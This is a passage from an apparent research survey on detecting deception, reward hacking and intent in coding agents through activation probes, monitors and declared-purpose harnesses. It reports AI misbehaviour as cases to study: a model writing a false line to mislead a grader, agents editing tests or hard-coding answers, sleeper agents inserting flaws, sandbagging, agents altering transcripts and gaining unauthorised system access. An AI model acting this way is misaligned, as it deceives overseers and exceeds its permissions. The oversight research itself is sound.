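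Anthropic's reports also describe unwritten reasoning about deception. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a training task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, and that none of this reasoning appeared in the model's output. The script proves that the line was false, but only the NLA's explanations indicate why the model wrote it.

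Developers already treat this ability as relevant to safety. In a risk report from early 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk was low partly because its models had "limited opaque reasoning abilities." In April, it assessed opaque reasoning again in a risk update on Mythos Preview, along with the model's ability to keep secrets. An argument that relies on models having to write down their plans becomes weaker as they get better at reasoning silently.

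## Whether a probe can detect an intention

An overseer who finds that a coding agent has changed a failing test will want to know why. Suppose an online shop takes 10% off large orders. One test checks that an order of exactly €50 costs €45, but the code charges the full €50. The agent makes the test pass by changing the expected price to €50. It may have meant to cheat because it couldn't fix the code. It may have thought the test was wrong, because a comment in the code says the discount starts above €50. Or the user may have told it to make the tests match the code.

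The edit is identical in all three cases. A probe that responds to it could be reading any of these:

- a topic: the text concerns cheating or changes to tests
- a plan: the agent's next actions include editing the test
- an intention: the agent is committed to its plan, and would look for another way to carry it out if the first one failed
- a motive: the agent's reason for the plan.

A topic probe would also respond when an agent refuses to change a test and explains why. A plan probe should respond equally to all three edits. A probe for the intention to change the test might do the same, since an agent may be just as committed to a change the user asked for as to one that hides a bug. The edit that hides a bug differs from the other two in its motive, so a probe for an intention to cheat has to detect the motive as well as the commitment.

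An agent's motives are hard to infer from a log, because the log shows the overseer only what the agent did. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps to predict the third. If a probe could show that the agent believed the test was right, the overseer could infer much more about what the agent wanted.

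Commitment is a little easier to study through behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures whether a model uses its abilities, as inferred from its performance on subtasks. By that standard, an agent that edits this test but easily fixes similar bugs elsewhere is failing to use an ability it has, unlike an agent that can't fix the bug at all.

### Maps and plans in a grid world

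In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for plans in an agent that had to reach a goal square on a grid. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, which Okcu and colleagues also studied, saw the whole grid as text before every move. The grids measured 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open rooms to mazes. The researchers recorded activations at three tokens just before the model reasoned about a move and three just after.

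The first probes decoded a map of the grid. Each received an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and classified that cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. A small neural network was right about 70% of the time. On 11 × 11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred and often showed the agent in several neighbouring cells, but the cell rated most likely to contain the agent was on average less than two steps from the true one.

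Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the two probes as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The design of the probes could also explain it. The linear probe's score for a label such as "agent" in the cell at (x, y) is

s = w·h + p·x + q·y + b

Within one grid, w·h is the same for every cell, so the activation h can only raise or lower the score for "agent" in all cells by the same amount. To mark the right cell, a probe has to compare the cell's position x with the agent's position, which requires multiplying x by something in h. A weighted sum can't do this, even if h contains the agent's coordinates in the simplest linear form. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer comparison.

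The researchers then checked the agent's moves against the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal in the true grid. They conclude that many of the agent's failures come from a poor representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That may be so, but in an open grid two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to its goal, so nearly half of all moves would be optimal on a map with the goal in a random place. Testing the moves against maps decoded from unrelated grids would have provided a baseline. The moves also fitted the true grid better than they fitted the decoded maps, so the maps are at best a rough record of what the agent acted on.

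To decode plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next ten moves at once from the model's activations. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using those from after, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, however, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, with all five moves correct in 7.3% of cases. Map accuracy also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider layout to the immediate move.

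For five moves, guessing would succeed only 0.1% of the time, which makes 7.3% look impressive. But agents in grids often keep going in the same direction. If the agent repeated its previous move 65% of the time, a probe that could decode only the next move, and then assumed no turns, would get five in a row with a probability of

0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.074

The repetition rate is hypothetical, but it shows how little planning the result requires. A test on paths that turn in the first few moves would be more informative.

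The decoded moves also don't amount to an intention. The agent chose again at every step, and the researchers didn't block its path to see whether it kept to a plan. Patching the activations to move the agent or the goal changed the agent's choices only when the researchers patched every layer at once. Patching single layers at the kind of tokens the probes read had no effect.

The agent's goal wasn't always clear either. In some grids the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent can thus seem to pursue a goal that nobody gave it when it may only be following a habit from training. Such a habit could also explain why an agent edits a test.

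### Probes for models trained to defect

The best-known result on harmful intentions comes from Anthropic's "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic's researchers tried in 2024 to detect which prompts would make a model defect in this way, using a probe that contained no information about dates or security flaws.

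They took two short texts, in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" or "yes". The probe's direction was the difference between the activations at the last token of each:

v = h(no) − h(yes)

To score a new prompt, they multiplied v by the activation at the prompt's last token. The AUROC was 99.3%, although the model had not yet written any code. The probe gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024 and low scores to other questions with the same date, so the scores didn't depend on the year alone.

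As a control, the researchers applied the same method to a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training, and it found nothing. Questions unrelated to danger also produced good probes, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, if they had an obvious true answer. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A random direction usually points only slightly along any given axis, so it can separate two groups this well only if they are very far apart. In the activations for coding questions, the axis of greatest variation separated prompts that would trigger a defection from those that wouldn't.

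In this report's terms, the probe detected a plan, or at least a state that reliably led to one. This does not establish whether the model was committed to anything. Smith and colleagues distinguish deception that depends on what the deceiver expects others to believe from conditioned deception, such as an opossum playing dead when threatened. A model that inserts flaws whenever it sees "2024" may be doing something closer to conditioned deception. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the clear signal might be partly an artifact of how they had inserted the behaviour.

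### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested the idea on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which nobody had trained to deceive. Their training examples came in pairs. In one, the user told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a dishonest one. The model's reply in both was the same true fact, so none of the training replies was deceptive. The researchers left out the last five tokens of the fact, so that the sentence could still have ended in a lie. A linear probe learned to tell from the activations on the rest of the reply which instruction the model had been given.

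They then applied the probe to replies the model had written itself, averaging its score over all the tokens in each reply:

| Test set | Situation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | The model plays a person with a reason to lie | 0.964 |
| Insider Trading Report | It reports to its manager on a trade made with inside information | 0.999 |
| Insider Trading Confirmation | The manager asks whether it knew about the merger | 0.974 |
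| Sandbagging | It has instructions to answer some science questions wrongly | 0.983 |

These AUROCs measure how well the probe separates deceptive replies from honest ones in the same test set, which is a demanding comparison. The third comparison includes only 24 honest replies. The researchers also set a threshold that only 1% of replies to ordinary, unrelated requests exceeded. At that threshold the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

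The probe also flagged many honest replies in the test sets as deceptive. In one roleplaying example, an employee admitted to having exaggerated their part in a project, and the probe scored this confession as more deceptive than practically every ordinary reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the probe responds partly to topic, meaning whether the situation has anything to do with deception. A probe that detected only topic would perfectly separate deceptive replies from unrelated chat but score 0.5, the chance level, within each test set. The actual probe did better than that, so topic can't be the whole explanation. The threshold was also sensitive to the choice of layer. Two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the deceptive replies about insider trading, though it still ranked them fairly well against honest ones.

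If a user tells a coding agent to report a failed fix truthfully, the agent could set off such a probe just by complying. In the discount example, an agent that writes "I changed the test, which I shouldn't have done" is confessing, as the employee was.

### How well deception probes generalise

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the same instructions on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, with ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. AUROC averaged only 0.689 across the sets, ranging from 0.984 on a game in which the model had to lie to 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict known facts. It was 0.518 on sandbagging. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

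In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would also explain an AUROC below 0.5.

They then trained probes on instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set raised it to 0.797, but this choice relied on the test results. In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the subject of the facts for 2.5%. The paper concludes that these probes detect deceptive intent rather than particular content.

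The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, because changing the wording also changes the topic, the role and the instruction, so the analysis can't isolate intent as the cause. Every dishonest training example also includes an instruction to pretend, so the probe might be detecting that the model is following that instruction. The agent whose user told it to change the test was also following an instruction.

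The low scores don't mean that the activations lack the information. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on roleplaying scored between 0.606 and 0.874 on Apollo's other three test sets, while probes trained on those sets scored 0.869 to 0.950. They split the activations into 100 main directions of variation, and using only 8 to 15 of these closed most of the gap. But picking the directions required labelled examples from the test sets. When a language model picked them from descriptions instead, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The original probe had apparently relied on surface features of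 the roleplaying scenes.

A larger and more varied training set may be a better remedy. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes that combine information from many layers and tokens. They tested the probes on coding agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of simulated work environments. Some agents had secret instructions to do a second task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The probe's AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions.

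The probe may have detected only the secret instructions, which were present from the start. The design gives some protection against this shortcut because steps before the agent began the second task counted as negatives. A detector of the instructions would score those steps the same as the positives, so if they made up a fifth of the negatives, it would reach an AUROC of only 0.90. The amount of protection depends on how many such steps there were.

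Their most convincing test used two models, both trained to deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same denial was a lie from that model but true from the other. With the written reasoning removed, the probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995, which a topic detector could not do. They also report that their probes are highly effective in a hidden-goal setting where Cooney had found probes ineffective.

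However, Hollinsworth and colleagues aim to detect knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false, and deliberately avoid claiming to detect intent. In the discount example, the inserted question would probably distinguish the agent that cheated from the one whose user asked for the change, because "No" would be a lie only from the agent that cheated. The agent that thought the test was wrong also did something the user hadn't asked for, so the probe might well flag it too.

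### Why planted behaviour may be easier to detect

Researchers can plant a behaviour by training a model on examples of it, or supply it with an instruction. Either way they know when it should occur, which gives them labels. It may also give the behaviour an unusually clear internal signal. A sleeper agent learns one rule with one exception, and thousands of training examples reward it for keeping the two apart. The simplest way to do so is to add a fixed vector to the hidden state whenever the exception applies:

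h = h₀ + s·v

Here s is 1 when the model will defect and 0 when it won't. Every defection moves the state in the same direction, and a single probe can find it. A model that picks up test editing in ordinary training has no such rule. It may edit tests after many failed fixes, when a test looks badly written, or when it is running out of steps, and each habit may have its own vector:

h = h₀ + s₁·v₁ + s₂·v₂ + …

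A probe trained on one of these habits detects another only to the extent that their vectors point in the same direction. Much of the activity during these habits also occurs when an agent honestly tries to correct a test.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared the two kinds directly. They trained a model to write programs and based its reward only on the two simplest tests for each problem, much as a hurried reviewer checks code. Human reviewers then mistook its wrong programs for correct ones 47.9% of the time, up from 29.6% before training. The researchers also modified the sleeper-agent probe to improve its performance. The modified probe worked well on a sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on their own model, even with the best settings they could find.

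This is good evidence that a probe's success on planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that was not planted. It is weaker evidence that the probe missed an intention to mislead, because the labels recorded only whether the program was wrong. A sleeper agent writes bad programs when a trigger is present, but the other model may have been unable to distinguish its bad programs from its good ones, in which case there was no intention for the probe to detect.

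Training a probe on instructed lies raises a similar problem, because the probe might detect an aim that ordinary agents don't have. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9.38% of cases when it only had something to gain and in 87.50% when it was instructed to deceive. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 53.12% and 85.94%. The uninstructed lies also took fewer forms, though the instructions included worked examples, which may account for part of the difference. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the related point that a model may be able to deceive while the aim of deceiving comes entirely from its prompt.

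However, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also detected lies by well-known open-weight models about politically sensitive topics. No researcher had planted those lies for the experiment, although developers may have trained the models to avoid the truth on such topics.

### Detecting reward hacking or detecting the adapter

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor for reward hacking, which is what the cheating agent does when it passes the tests without fixing the code. For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. They trained the "hack" adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of examples of gaming an evaluation, and the "control" adapter on ordinary instructions and answers.

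The monitor uses sparse autoencoders to convert the activations in the last four layers into features. A linear classifier for each layer then estimates, token by token, whether the activations came from the hack adapter or the control adapter. The monitor's score is the average of these estimates, and a score of 0.5 or higher counts as reward hacking.

The classifier learned which adapter was running, because every token from the hack adapter was a positive example, even in an honest answer. The adapters were trained on different texts and may have differed in tone, length and vocabulary as well as honesty. A classifier could separate them perfectly using any one of these differences.

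Wilhelm and colleagues also tested adapters that the classifier hadn't seen, whose training data was 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The monitor's average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples. This would happen whether the monitor detected hacking or the style of the hacking examples, since an adapter trained on more of them would pick up more of their style.

The comparison with individual answers is more relevant. GPT-4o judged whether each answer gamed the evaluation, and the monitor's agreement with those judgments, measured by F1, ranged from 0.760 to 0.961 for the adapters trained on at least some hacking data. But flagging everything can give a high F1, as the comparison with Tahimic and Cheng's alarm feature showed. If 82% of an adapter's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.90, about the same as the monitor's score on the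 hack adapter for Falcon3-7B. An F1 score is therefore informative only when the share of hacks is also known. A decisive test would collect several answers from one adapter to the same prompt, some hacks and some honest, and check whether the monitor ranks the hacks higher.

The same doubt affects the results on timing. During written reasoning, the monitor's score started high and fell for Llama, but rose towards the end for Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues interpret this as misaligned computation emerging at different times in different models. The pattern may also arise because the two adapters' reasoning differs most at the beginning for Llama and at the end for Qwen.

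Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, point out that Wilhelm and colleagues' labels identify the adapter, so they use one model throughout. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B solved programming problems, and had GPT-5.4 judge from the final files whether a run contained a shortcut, such as a changed test or a hard-coded answer. An attempted shortcut counted even if it failed. They compared shortcut and honest runs on each of 239 problems, so a monitor could not tell the runs apart by adapter or problem difficulty. A monitor that combined activations with simple features of the files reached an average AUROC of 0.997.

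This is strong evidence that a monitor can detect the act. We can learn much less from it about the activations, because the file features contribute to the score, and 98.2% of the shortcuts in runs with editable tests involved changing the tests, which anyone can see by comparing two versions of a file. It also doesn't show why the model took the shortcuts. The prompts for editable tests told it to get a passing result "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", and under a neutral prompt with read-only tests only 0.9% of runs contained a shortcut. The detectors still worked on separate runs without this permission, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00, so they weren't relying only on the prompt. But since the labels describe files, an agent that changed the expected price because it thought the test was wrong could get the same label as one that cheated.

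### Labels and controls that would support "intends"

Researchers need labels for an agent's commitment and its motive before they can say that it intends to cheat. One source is the agent's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models when it states the aim outright. But a probe trained on such labels may learn to detect only intentions the agent has written down, which a monitor can read anyway. Labels from fictional scenes are worse, because the model may not be trying to fool anyone. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent in a MASK scenario, for example, it added stage directions such as "I snap to attention", which suggests that it was writing fiction.

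Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation and observing what the model does. For a coding agent, researchers could save a run just before it edits the test and continue it under several conditions. These are the responses one would expect in the discount example:

| Reason for the edit | Agent sees proof that the test is right | User forbids changes to this test | Test file is locked |
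|---|---|---|---|
| Means to cheat | Makes the edit anyway | Looks for another shortcut | Hard-codes €45 for that one order |
| Thinks the test is wrong | Fixes the code | Tells the user about the problem | Tells the user about the problem |
| Was told to | Asks the user what to do | Leaves the test alone | Reports that it couldn't make the change |

The first two columns test the motive, and the last tests commitment. A model won't respond identically every time, so each condition needs many continuations. With 20 continuations, an observed rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The probe would then have to predict the pattern of responses from the hidden state at the point where the researchers saved the run, before they introduced any of the conditions.

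A probe could distinguish the third agent from the others by detecting only the user's instruction. To prevent this, researchers could include an instruction to change a test in every prompt but have it refer to a different test in half of them. They could control for topic with runs in which the agent discusses changing the test but decides against it. As with predictions of failure, they should compare runs only within the same task and model, and test whether a monitor that reads the text can predict the same responses. Intervening on the decoded state should also change the responses in the table, as well as the edit.

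Separate probes for the parts of a motive would also help. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes probes for the model's judgement of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of the reward, and its reasoning about exploits. These probes read the activations at the end of a prompt that contains a fixed task and solution, so they can't merely detect what the model has just done. In the discount example, an agent that cheats should represent its code as wrong and a passing result as likely, while one that thinks the test is wrong should represent its code as right. A reliable probe for the agent's belief about its code would therefore be a large step towards detecting this motive.

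Many agents that edit tests may have no motive of this kind. Smith and colleagues think that when training leads a model to modify tests, the behaviour is probably closer to a reflex than a strategy. Such an agent might edit a test even after seeing proof that the test is right, but do nothing in particular if the file is locked. It would then be wrong to say that the agent intended to cheat, although the shop would still be charging the wrong price.

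## What hidden states can add to the oversight of coding agents

The shop in the discount example can restore its test without knowing why the agent changed it. Much oversight can likewise proceed without knowing the agent's reasons. Someone has to decide whether to give an agent a task, stop its run, accept its change, send the session to a person, or explain an incident afterwards. Some of these decisions need much weaker evidence than proof of a belief.

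### Who can read activations

A developer can record the hidden states of its own models, and anyone who hosts an open-weight model can do the same for that model. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet gets only text, which often leaves out some of the reasoning. That customer could use a probe's output only if the developer ran the probe and shared its output.

Even a developer is unlikely to keep every hidden state. The median run in Silva and colleagues' data has 36,000 tokens, and each hidden state has 2,048 entries. At two bytes per entry, one layer takes up

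36,000 × 2,048 × 2 ≈ 147 million bytes

and all 40 layers take up about 5.9 gigabytes. The text is far smaller, and a researcher can feed it through the model again later, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did.

Recomputing hidden states from a transcript works only if the model is still available and the transcript is unaltered, and neither is certain after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the outside inquiry relied on transcripts, some of which the agents had partly altered, and that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. Feeding an altered transcript through a model produces hidden states for a text the model never wrote. An operator can avoid both problems by running a probe during the session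 and storing its output, only one number per token, where the agent can't reach it.

For closed models, Henry suggests that outsiders run a smaller open-weight model on the same text and read its activations. This may be a useful way to monitor the text, but it can't show what the original agent represented. In the database case, the smaller model might represent the fix as broken while the agent represented it as working.

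### Assigning a task

Before an agent starts work, the overseer wants to know how likely it is to finish the task. That depends on the task's difficulty, so a probe that picks up difficulty is useful here, even though difficulty makes its score hard to interpret for a single run. An AUROC pooled across tasks is therefore a suitable measure, and the probe only has to predict success, whether or not it finds a belief.

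Probes on the prompt predict success, but Lugoloobi and colleagues found them little or no better than a classifier that counts the words of the task. In replays by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the best policies for choosing tasks used another model's success rates instead of activations. An overseer should try past results and a simple text classifier first, and add a probe only if it improves on them.

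The overseer also needs a probability of success for each task, not just a ranking. Suppose an attempt costs €20 in computation and review, and a finished task is worth €100. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.2. If a probe ranks tasks correctly but gives each one half its true probability, the overseer will turn down every task whose real chance is between 0.2 and 0.4. The overseer would find this error by comparing the probe's outputs with results on their own tasks.

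### Stopping a run

An overseer may want to stop a run because it is going to fail or because it is going to do harm. Early monitors fall far short of the within-task AUROC of about 0.84 that they would need to save computation by stopping failing runs. Preventing harm can justify many more false alarms, because the harm may cost far more than a lost run. Let p be the probability that a flagged run will do harm, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of stopping a harmless run. Stopping is worthwhile if

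p·H > (1 − p)·C, which means p > C/(C + H)

If C is €10 and H is €10,000, the overseer should stop the run at any probability above about 0.1%. Pausing the run until someone has reviewed it makes C even smaller.

Evidence of an agent's plan is enough to decide whether to stop it. An overseer should stop an agent that is about to delete a production database, whether the agent is malicious or confused. But the signal has to come before the action, and it has to work on agents that nobody trained to misbehave. Probes for deception and reward hacking have scored well in test environments. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, proposes using them to pause runs in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026).

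Text can also provide an early warning. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, which Henry quotes, OpenAI states that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if the monitor had been running. That is OpenAI's own estimate about an incident it already understood, but it suggests that the most urgent improvement was to turn on the existing monitor.

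### Accepting a change

Tests and code review provide most of the evidence for accepting a change. A probe adds to that evidence only if it can distinguish working changes from broken ones among those that pass both, and an AUROC computed over all changes doesn't measure that.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 600 work. All 600 pass the tests that the agent can run, but so do 100 of the 400 broken changes. Across the 240,000 pairs of one working and one broken change, a probe that recovers only the test result ranks 600 × 300 = 180,000 correctly and ties on the other 60,000. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (180,000 + 30,000)/240,000, or 0.875. Among the 700 changes that passed, its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help a reviewer tell which of them work.

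Silva and colleagues' score of 0.83 covers all programs, including those with obvious test failures. Researchers could use the same data for a better comparison by keeping only the states in which the agent's most recent test run had passed, then checking whether the probe still predicts the result of the benchmark's own tests. Until someone does this, there is little reason to accept or reject a change based on a probe's prediction.

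Other methods give a reviewer more information and need no access to activations. Yang and colleagues' detector, for example, uses only the agent's report and the log. Two designs from late 2026 go further by making the agent commit in writing before it acts.

### Declared purposes and observed effects

A log shows that an agent commented out a line of a test, but not whether it was experimenting or hiding a failure. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a harness that makes the model explain each command in advance:

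1. With every shell command, the model has to declare a type and give a reason of at least 20 characters. Three of the seven types are read-only: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four cover setting up, making a lasting change, reverting a change and cleaning up. The harness refuses to run a command without a valid declaration.

2. The harness compares the files in the workspace before and after the command.

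3. It records a contradiction if the effects prove the declared type false, for instance if a read-only command changed a file. It also flags any change to protected files, such as the tests, whatever the model declared.

4. It writes the declaration and the effects to a journal that the agent can't edit.

Bobadilla and colleagues tested the harness on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification. An honest agent should report the faulty test, and an agent that passes all the tests has either changed them or written code to match the error. Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3 completed 400 runs and cheated in 49 of them. The agents disclosed the cheating in their declared reasons in 44 of those 49 runs (90%, 95% confidence interval 78% to 96%). One agent wrote that it was adding a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

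The comparison with effects added very little to this result, because it found contradictions in only three runs, and in all three the models had already disclosed the cheating in their reasons. The models made most edits with file tools, and the harness assigns the type of those edits itself, so there was no declared type to contradict. The 90% therefore measures how openly these two models explained themselves when the harness's findings had no consequences for them.

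An overseer would also need to know the false-alarm rate and whether the declarations disclose more than the agents' ordinary reasoning would. The experiment measured neither, because the human raters assessed the reasons only in runs that had cheated, and Bobadilla and colleagues didn't compare these agents with agents that wrote no declarations.

In three of the five undisclosed cases, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." The reason may well have been true, because the benchmark's creators deliberately put errors in the tests. These agents resemble the one in the discount example that changed a test because it thought the test was wrong. A reviewer who sees the reason next to a flag on the test file can decide whether to accept the edit without knowing the agent's motive.

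### Forecasts scored against outcomes

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) has the agent predict what its next action will do. Before each action, the agent summarizes the situation in one written sentence, writes down a forecast and states whether it trusts the forecast or abstains. The forecast covers whether the next check will pass and whether the command will run without an error. An agent that abstains still takes the action but doesn't commit to the forecast. The harness then runs the command and scores the forecast.

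The model first learns this format from recorded runs that contain correct forecasts. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for solving tasks and for trusting the right forecasts. A trusted forecast earns α if it is right and costs γ if it is wrong, where

γ = α·q\*/(1 − q\*)

and q\* is a target accuracy. If the forecast has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for trusting it is p·α − (1 − p)·γ, which is positive exactly when p is above q\*. With α = 1 and q\* = 0.8, for example, γ is 4. Trusting a forecast with p = 0.9 earns 0.5 on average, while trusting one with p = 0.7 loses 0.5.

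Abstaining also carries a small penalty, κ, so the model does best to trust forecasts slightly below the target. If κ is 0.25 in the example, trusting beats abstaining when 5p − 4 > −0.25, or p > 0.75. An overseer who takes "trust" to guarantee 80% accuracy would be slightly too optimistic.

During reinforcement learning, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%. Training raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 25.0% to 57.2%. A matched model trained without the written forecasts reached about 51%, so forecasting accounted for only 6.2 points of the gain.

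The forecasts meet some of the criteria for belief better than most probe readings do. Executing an action shows whether its forecast was accurate, and one version of the system uses the forecasts to choose actions. When the model abstains or predicts a failure, that version proposes several alternative actions, ranks them by their forecasts and carries out the highest-ranked one. The one-sentence summary lacks this support because nothing checks it and Ge and colleagues don't train the model on it during the second stage.

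Scoring a forecast requires the agent to run a check. In the database case, the agent reported success without restarting the server, so there would have been no outcome to compare with its forecast. A 69% hit rate is also hard to judge without knowing how often the checks fail, since always predicting the more common result might do nearly as well.

An agent's written forecasts would make a good baseline for probes. Researchers could take the hidden state just before the agent writes its forecast and test whether a probe on that state predicts the outcome better than the forecast does. If the probe does better, the agent has information that it isn't reporting, and an overseer has a reason to read its activations.

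### Sending a session to a person

A signal that is often wrong can still help an overseer choose which sessions a person should review. How often it is wrong depends heavily on how rare bad sessions are.

Suppose that one session in 1,000 is bad, and that a monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and 1% of good ones. A million sessions include 1,000 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 900. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 good ones, or 9,990. The share of alarms that are real is

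900/(900 + 9,990) ≈ 8.3%

At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 1,800 hours, mostly on sessions with nothing wrong.

The base rate of bad sessions matters more here than the quality of the monitor. If half of all sessions were bad, about 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Goodfire found rates at least that high on three benchmarks, where three open models engaged in reward hacking, broadly defined, in 50% to 96% of runs. A monitor can therefore do very well on a benchmark and still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use, if few sessions there are bad.

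A second check can help a great deal, depending on how the overseer combines it with the first. In the table, the second check also catches 90% of bad sessions. It flags 1% of good ones, except in the third row, where it tends to repeat the first check's mistakes and flags 30% of that check's false alarms.

| Design | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
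| First check alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Second check on flagged sessions, independent errors | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Second check on flagged sessions, shared errors | 810 | 2,997 | 21% |
| Both checks on all sessions, alarm from either | 990 | 19,880 | 4.7% |

Activations may be most useful in the second row. A monitor that reads the text and a probe that reads hidden states might make different mistakes, though a probe that mainly detects the topic would wrongly flag many of the same harmless sessions as the monitor. Researchers would have to measure how many harmless sessions both flag, because comparing their AUROCs doesn't show this overlap.

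Long sessions create another problem. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of steps and its errors were independent, then over the 52 steps of a median coding run it would raise at least one false alarm in

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

of good runs. To keep the rate at 1% per run, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 5,000.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage scan of about 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic ran after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

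Four incidents are too few to establish how reliable the scan was. A scan that caught 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. Coverage matters as well as accuracy. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of sessions that also had internet access. A probe would have missed it too if nobody had run it on those sessions.

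### Monitors in production

Some developers already use probes as the first of several checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0 of the company's system for monitoring internal traffic. The later layers are a model that reviews sessions, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

Probes suit the first layer of oversight because they take little compute. A linear probe on a hidden state with 2,048 entries needs about 2,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 3 billion active weights needs roughly 3 billion. The probe adds less than a millionth to the computation, so an operator can run it on every session and reserve more demanding checks for the sessions it flags.

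Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built similar systems to guard against misuse, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026). In both, probes read the model's hidden states, and a language model examines what they flag. Anthropic's probes read every layer and cover requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read a single middle layer and cover cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, known ways around the safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method tested. Both systems look for dangerous requests from users, which is probably easier than detecting an agent's own beliefs or aims because the request is in the text.

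Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Researchers have found invented details in such translations, which is a good reason for that caution, and for not concluding that an agent misbehaved because a single sentence in a translation mentions deception.

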